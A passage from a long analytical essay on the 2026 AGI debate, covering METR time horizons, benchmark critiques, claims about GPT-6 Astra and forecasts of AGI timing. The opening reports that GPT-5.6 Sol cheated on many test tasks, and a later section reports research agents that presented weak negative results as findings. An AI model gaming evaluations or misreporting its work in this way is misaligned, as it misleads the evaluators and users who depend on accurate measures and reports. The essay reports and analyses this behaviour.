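| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave those runs out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. With so few long tasks, a handful of runs can change the estimate substantially.

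Each rule also has a defect. Counting every cheating run as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

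METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. The lowest figure fits that judgement best. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

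### Whether long tasks show generality

Completing long tasks arguably takes more than narrow skill. METR excludes work that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A model has to plan, detect mistakes and keep track of its progress.

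METR's time horizons also bear on the lack of long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider a major gap. Models with fixed weights now complete some software tasks that take a person a day or two, so they evidently don't need to store new memories in their weights for work of that length. However, METR's tasks are self-contained. METR compares them to work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, so they don't test whether a model can use weeks of accumulated context.

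The range of subjects is a bigger limitation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that the chart covers software development, not general intelligence. He argues that a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do most things that people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR agrees about the scope. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is 16 hours in software, a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter would be about one minute.

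Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on a model, but it doesn't undermine the evidence of progress, because METR applies the same bar to every model.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin focuses on how the tasks differ from real work, drawing on METR's own list of differences. A program must be able to score each task, which leaves less room for judgement. The tasks involve no other people or agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can complete a day's programming could clearly affect programmers' work. But he is right that the horizons are based on unusually tidy tasks. METR found that agents do worse on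 messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

These limits may have a common cause. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Newsroom America notes that this has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's automatic scoring therefore favours tasks that developers can most easily train models to do, which are well-structured problems in Roitblat's terms.

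OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By comparison, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 80% of METR's three-hour tasks if its success rate fell as steeply with task length as GPT-5's. The type of work also made a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

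Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart imply. His first point is well supported. The second depends on the success rate, because at lower rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long.

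Other tests of real work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what to measure, which is also central to the choice test.

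### Two research questions without a scoring program

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined this kind of judgement in the most detail. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, the model for tables. The findings were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look them up.

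For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing credit and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had worked on the questions for months, then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed hypotheses close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. They then presented the weak negative results as real findings. So they failed part of the choice test, because they could not choose data that would settle the question.

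The agents also handled setbacks badly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first harness caused them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. The agents had six days for questions that had taken people months, but they finished with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, so a lack of time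 or money doesn't explain why they stopped where they did.

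## The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI already existed, despite results like these. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued for this in *Nature* in February. OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made similar claims in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had defended the idea in 2023. It compared language models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that we recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though today's computers far surpass it.

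### Chen and colleagues' argument from behaviour

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* both describe the *Nature* essay. Its argument has four steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It needs breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence in each.
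2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
3. The leading language models converse as well as people and solve expert problems in several fields.
4. By reasonable standards, therefore, they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the third step into tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and here they point to a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any people achieve it.

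The 73% is less impressive than it sounds because the judges identified the real people as human much less often. The test therefore seems to measure how human a conversation feels rather than how well either party thinks. The expert results are better evidence, although olympiad problems are well-structured in Roitblat's sense.

Much of the essay rejects further demands that critics make of AI:

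| Demand | Chen and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| It must not make things up | People have false memories and biases too |
| It must have a body | Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence |
| It must set its own goals | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent |
| It must have a model of the world | Predicting what would happen in other circumstances is enough |
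| It must learn from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one |
| It must be fast or profitable | These are possible results of intelligence, not part of it |

Some of the replies fit badly with the first step. Daniel Story points out in the comments at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require a body, even though people use their bodies for some cognitive tasks. Limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

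The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacks the second step in the same discussion. In principle, a machine could converse perfectly without any intelligence by storing a suitable reply to every possible message and looking up the right one. No one could build it, because there are 27¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁴³) possible messages of just 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because his point is that correct output and intelligence are different things.

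This shows that intelligence can't be defined as correct output, but correct output can still be evidence of intelligence. Maudlin accepts such evidence for people. He thinks it is weaker for a machine because we know engineers built the machine to produce correct output, just as a shopper should look more closely at fruit after learning that the shop also stocks convincing fakes.

### The reply about benchmarks

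Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. Their argument also has four steps:

1. AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including new ones.
2. Benchmarks test separate skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models to do well on them.
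3. Different processes can produce the same answers, so a high score doesn't show that a system has the abilities a person would need to get that score.
4. High scores therefore don't establish AGI, and evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that current models lack the necessary flexibility and reliability.

They conclude that Chen and colleagues have confused an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence with intelligence itself.

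The first step is only partly right. Legg and Hutter did define intelligence by a wide range of environments, but the meaning of AGI that Goertzel and Legg popularised from 2001 is very close to the one in the *Nature* essay. Chen and colleagues did not invent a weaker definition, though the one they chose leaves out learning to solve new problems.

For the second step, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable when the data changed slightly. This is their strongest evidence. A model that answers equally well without the key inputs must have relied on other features that happened to correlate with the right answer. Researchers can't detect this from a benchmark score unless they alter the data.

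Their examples for the third step include pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they hadn't seen before. Nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often withheld a firm judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was explicit in the input.

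However, the researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by observing the models' behaviour in harder cases. This supports testing behaviour more thoroughly and counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into the underlying process.

Their economic evidence is weaker. One economist estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast that depends on how companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Two of the studies they cite on workplace tasks date from 2023, long before the models Chen and colleagues discussed.

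### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

The dispute resumed when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was less definite elsewhere. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he leaves readers to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one to cross most people's threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes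 that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

Brockman had given a clearer criterion in the spring. He told an interviewer then that he was "70 to 80% there", R&D World reports, and that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. It would still be uneven, but it would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra's published results can be compared with this standard:

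| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

Astra fails more than a quarter of the computer tasks and most of the workflow tasks, so it appears to fall short of Brockman's earlier standard. Human scores on the same tests would make the comparison firmer, since people don't complete every office task either. Astra does improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Standard reports that Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 minutes for Astra.

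On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts this as his third such declaration. He had said the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had proposed an unusual test, which was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. Huang thought it already could, but added that the company need not stay that valuable. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. He didn't mention the billion-dollar test in September, and no one has shown that Astra could pass it.

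Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim, as Marcus immediately pointed out. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

### What outside researchers made of Astra

AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence, since neither executive had named one. Astra's clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3. For two older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on evidence from previous GPT models instead of a trial of Astra. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it can create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

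Nobody had directly tested Astra for some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. There is no generally accepted test of AGI, so passing any one test would not settle whether Astra qualifies.

AGI Society also warns against adding together what different systems can do. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would be the same mistake as calling a collection of narrow programs general.

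Two Australian researchers gave different reasons for doubting OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He's probably right, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would answer that a few strange failures show blind spots, not a lack of general intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, who studies how to evaluate AI, said that Astra has not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. If there is no such definition, however, it follows only that nobody can say whether Astra qualifies.

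The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". GPT-5.6 had moved his old playlists to another music service for him, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He also looked at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, which barely moved when Astra was released. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring 10% growth would push them towards 10%.

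This suggests that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon. It's much weaker evidence about what Astra can do, because companies could take years to make use of a system that matched people at most cognitive work.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality:

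1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
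7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. The tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even.

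Marcus and Brundage themselves say that ordinary adults could do the first four tasks, that the next two need an expert, and that the last four would be hard even for the most proficient people. A system could therefore do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or a typical expert can do and still score only six. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This is a fair criticism of the pass mark, because failing to write a prizewinning screenplay doesn't show whether a system is as general as a well-educated adult.

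The evidence for Astra is strongest on tasks 4 and 10. ARC-AGI-3 covers part of task 4, but its simple grid games are far from "almost any" video game. OpenAI's use of Astra to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to task 10. An unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, says that Marcus counts only one or two of the ten tasks as met. The judges have not yet ruled on any of them.

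### The objection that AI learns too slowly

Another objection is that AI has many skills, but these do not amount to general intelligence. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little new data.

Its main example is AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate a large collection of human games and then, by the essay's figures, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth and turned professional only at 35 would have had about 23 years of playing time. Even with this deliberately high estimate of human practice, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar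 did.

The ratio is still about 1,700 to one if we count every hour of those 35 years as practice, on the grounds that people also learn from everything else they do, whereas AlphaStar started with nothing.

The essay then claims that having a skill includes adapting to change. AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed after training, so it couldn't respond when opponents worked out how it played. Its success rate levelled off in the top league, which has only about 200 players in each region. Some leading players suspected that these players had met AlphaStar repeatedly and learned to beat it. The essay calls this evidence anecdotal, but the reasoning is plausible, since a system with fixed habits could win a best-of-five match in one sitting but lose a best-of-100 match played over a month.

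The essay argues that more computing power would not close the gap. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. There is also little data on many skills, such as psychotherapy and private negotiation. Much of what people do keeps changing, so an AI that needs thousands of times more examples than a person would always be behind.

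Chen and colleagues' example of a chess master does not answer this well. If two players were equally strong but one had needed only a tenth of the practice, we would expect that player to learn the next game faster too, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

In-context learning is a better answer to the claim that AI always needs far more experience than people. AlphaStar could improve only by changing its weights, but Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 without doing so, and ARC Prize found that it usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The claim is therefore out of date, at least for unfamiliar games with simple rules. The essay's supporters can still count Astra's enormous amount of earlier training as experience, as Chollet would.

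The energy argument has also become less convincing. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply within six months, even though the world's electricity supply had not multiplied. Better training methods, or training on more relevant material, can evidently produce some of the gains the essay expected only from scale.

In-context learning doesn't provide memory from one session to the next. Brockman responds in Stratechery that an AI can write things down. He considers the difference between storing a memory in the model's weights and storing it in a file of notes a detail, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He also said that notes had worked far better than he would have expected two years earlier, when people thought models would need extremely long inputs.

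The hard part of keeping notes is picking out what will matter later from everything that happened. This task is close to the choice test, and difficulty with it hurt Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since an AI that wrote 500 words after each game of a best-of-100 match would end up with 50,000 words, about the length of a short novel.

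Brockman said that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models the right way to do things at the company, and that some of these now made Astra's work worse. He took this as a sign of progress, because Astra could find better methods by itself. It also means that someone has to notice when an instruction is out of date.

The evidence on learning over several days is less favourable. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested never fundamentally changed their approach in six days, even after repeated criticism, but they used models older than Astra. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether Astra would do better, because people finish its games in minutes and the games never change to counter the player. A month of matches against people who were studying Astra's play would be a much better test.

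### LeCun's argument about the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of how the physical world works that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. He thinks text contains too little of this knowledge. He estimates that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

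Training the same kind of model on video doesn't easily solve the problem. A language model predicts the next token by giving a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possibilities. A small colour picture, 256 pixels square, consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible next frames has more than 470,000 digits. Most of the detail in a frame is also irrelevant. Someone watching a car approach a red light can predict that it will stop, but not how every leaf behind it will move. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict a simplified description of the next scene and ignore the rest. Such a system has to learn which features matter, so his argument is partly about understanding multidimensional data.

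Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can say what would happen under different circumstances. Language models can often do this, for example by saying what would happen to a glass pushed off a table. That doesn't show they could catch the glass, or predict where the pieces would land.

Astra offers a more direct answer, because the program it wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 maze game amounted to a model of how the game worked. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such explicit models. In a first reaction that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's product builds them, and said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. So a system built around a language model can construct a working model of a small, unfamiliar world. But that world was a grid with fixed rules, and LeCun's argument concerns a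 world that is continuous, noisy and only partly visible.

### Which disagreements are about the word

If both sides watched Astra for a year and agreed about every success and failure, the factual part of the dispute would disappear. They would know whether Astra keeps its abilities when the data changes slightly, whether it improves over a month of work, and whether an eight-year-old can still beat it at something simple.

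The rest of the dispute would remain, because Chen and colleagues would still say that a system can be generally intelligent without a body, its own goals or fast learning, and their critics would still require at least one of these. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds the same kind of problem in the *Nature* essay, which moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. According to Information Age, OpenAI's Sam Altman has given up on the term "AGI", calling it an "irrelevant marketing term".

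When people disagree about a word, it helps to know whether they chose their meaning before or after seeing the results.

| Who | Criterion | Fixed before the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged in tiers | The definition was, but they published the tiers afterwards |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable competence in new situations | Yes, but without a pass mark |
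| Brockman | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Yes, in the spring, but he didn't apply it to Astra |
| Huang | A company worth $1 billion | He accepted it in March and gave no criterion in September |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Yes, in December 2024 |

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop their AGI score but answered Huang with the ten tasks. The accusation is partly unfair, since Marcus had agreed the tasks with Brundage almost a year before the AGI score appeared, and long before Astra. But after seeing Astra, he chose to cite the tasks, which call for Nobel-level discoveries, instead of the score, which is based on a well-educated adult.

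## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2028 to the end of the century. Much of that spread comes from disagreement over what would count as AGI, but forecasts also vary with who made them and when.

### Four forecasts and their targets

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the earliest date. Members of this small research group wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median, the date by which he thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to exist, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported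 that its timelines had become slightly shorter again and that it was somewhat more confident in them, because it had improved its model and its evidence. An automated coder could be useless at everything except software, so it need not be general.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from members of the public, has two questions about AGI. The easier one is when a single system will hold a convincing conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance test, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Metaculus calls this "weakly general AI". The harder one is when a system will hold a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car from written instructions. In late July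 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. Assembling the car requires controlling a robot, which probably explains part of the four-year gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

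- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median of 2047. A footnote in the same post instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, so a panelist using it would reasonably give a later date.

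The fourth forecast comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. They answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers estimated a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

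| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, easier question | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | Four tests, none physical | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | Four tests, including a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
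| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Better than strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The events explain the order of the first three rows fairly well, but not the rest. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. But the researchers put "every occupation" 56 years after "every task". Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of puzzles and office work, while "every occupation" makes them think of plumbers and surgeons.

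The dates from the two expert surveys are also in the opposite order from what their definitions imply. A machine that is better and cheaper than people at every task would easily meet the institute's standard, which excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits a higher cost. The institute's date should therefore be earlier, but it is eight years later. The institute's definition also requires a commercial product and the agreement of a panel, but those seem unlikely to take eight years, so the two groups of experts probably have different expectations.

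Neither group represents everyone who works on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But AI Impacts, which received replies from only about 10% of the researchers it invited, thinks its survey underrepresents people at the leading companies because those companies now publish less. Company leaders tend to expect much faster progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence imply.

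### What the panel's 2050 means

It would be easy to read the panel's answer as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But 2050 is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave those futures a probability of 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The panel also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying these by 0.80 gives overall chances of 20% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not around 2057, according to the panel's estimates.

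These results are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

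The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 27%. Expert C doubts that AGI will ever come but thinks it will come soon if it does, which is consistent. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers first and then taking the median.

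A single median also hides how much the experts disagree. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower. Across all their questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

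The panelists were predicting what the panel will agree on, which also complicates the forecasts. A question of that kind led to an error in the institute's first report, which it corrected after a reader pointed it out in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to say that AI progress has been rapid doesn't necessarily see a 30% chance of rapid progress. They might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 30% of the panel will misjudge it. For the AGI question, panelists gave the probability that a majority will agree, which is closer to the probability of the event. But the survey is due to run for only three years, so nobody is likely to poll this panel in 2050.

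### Early dates: extending the trends

The simplest argument for an early date is that AI has improved steadily on many measures and will reach the human level soon if this trend continues. The AI Futures Project's original model uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters estimate the time horizon an automated coder would need, and from that how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) it would take to reach that horizon. They then estimate when companies will have that much.

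METR's tasks are mostly software, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. It uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% by the autumn of 2025. Progress was broad and gradual, with few sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks.

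If we take the rates as exactly 60% and 70%, the odds of success rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1 in fifteen months. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about 11:1 by early 2030, a success rate of 92%. Mertens and colleagues give a range of 88% to 97% by 2030 for most text-based tasks.

The best objection to this forecast is that its target may not amount to AGI, even if the trend continues. Success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's standard is work better than that of nine professionals out of ten. The tasks are also limited to those that somebody has already defined and a language model could plausibly attempt, which leaves out most of the work of deciding what the task should be. A success rate of 92% in 2030 would therefore be compatible with AGI in 2032 or in 2050.

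Even on METR's own measure, the experts expect slower progress than the trend implies. The institute asked when a model will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or nine months even at the average rate since 2019. The experts' median date suggests that they either expect a sharp slowdown or did not do this calculation.

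### Early dates: AI speeding up AI research

Trend extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its present rate, but progress could accelerate if AI did more of the research. Better AI would do research faster, which would produce better AI sooner. This is why the AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, although such a system would not be AGI.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose that each improvement doubles the speed of research and that the first takes 12 months. If the next needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 9 months, the one after takes just under 7, and the whole series fits into four years, however many improvements it includes. In reality something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress first. But if each improvement needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes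 18 months and the third takes 27, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

Parts of the process that AI can't speed up also limit the gain. If coding and data analysis take up 60% of a project's time and AI does them ten times faster, the project takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two such bottlenecks, which are that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to find out whether a new algorithm improves a model.

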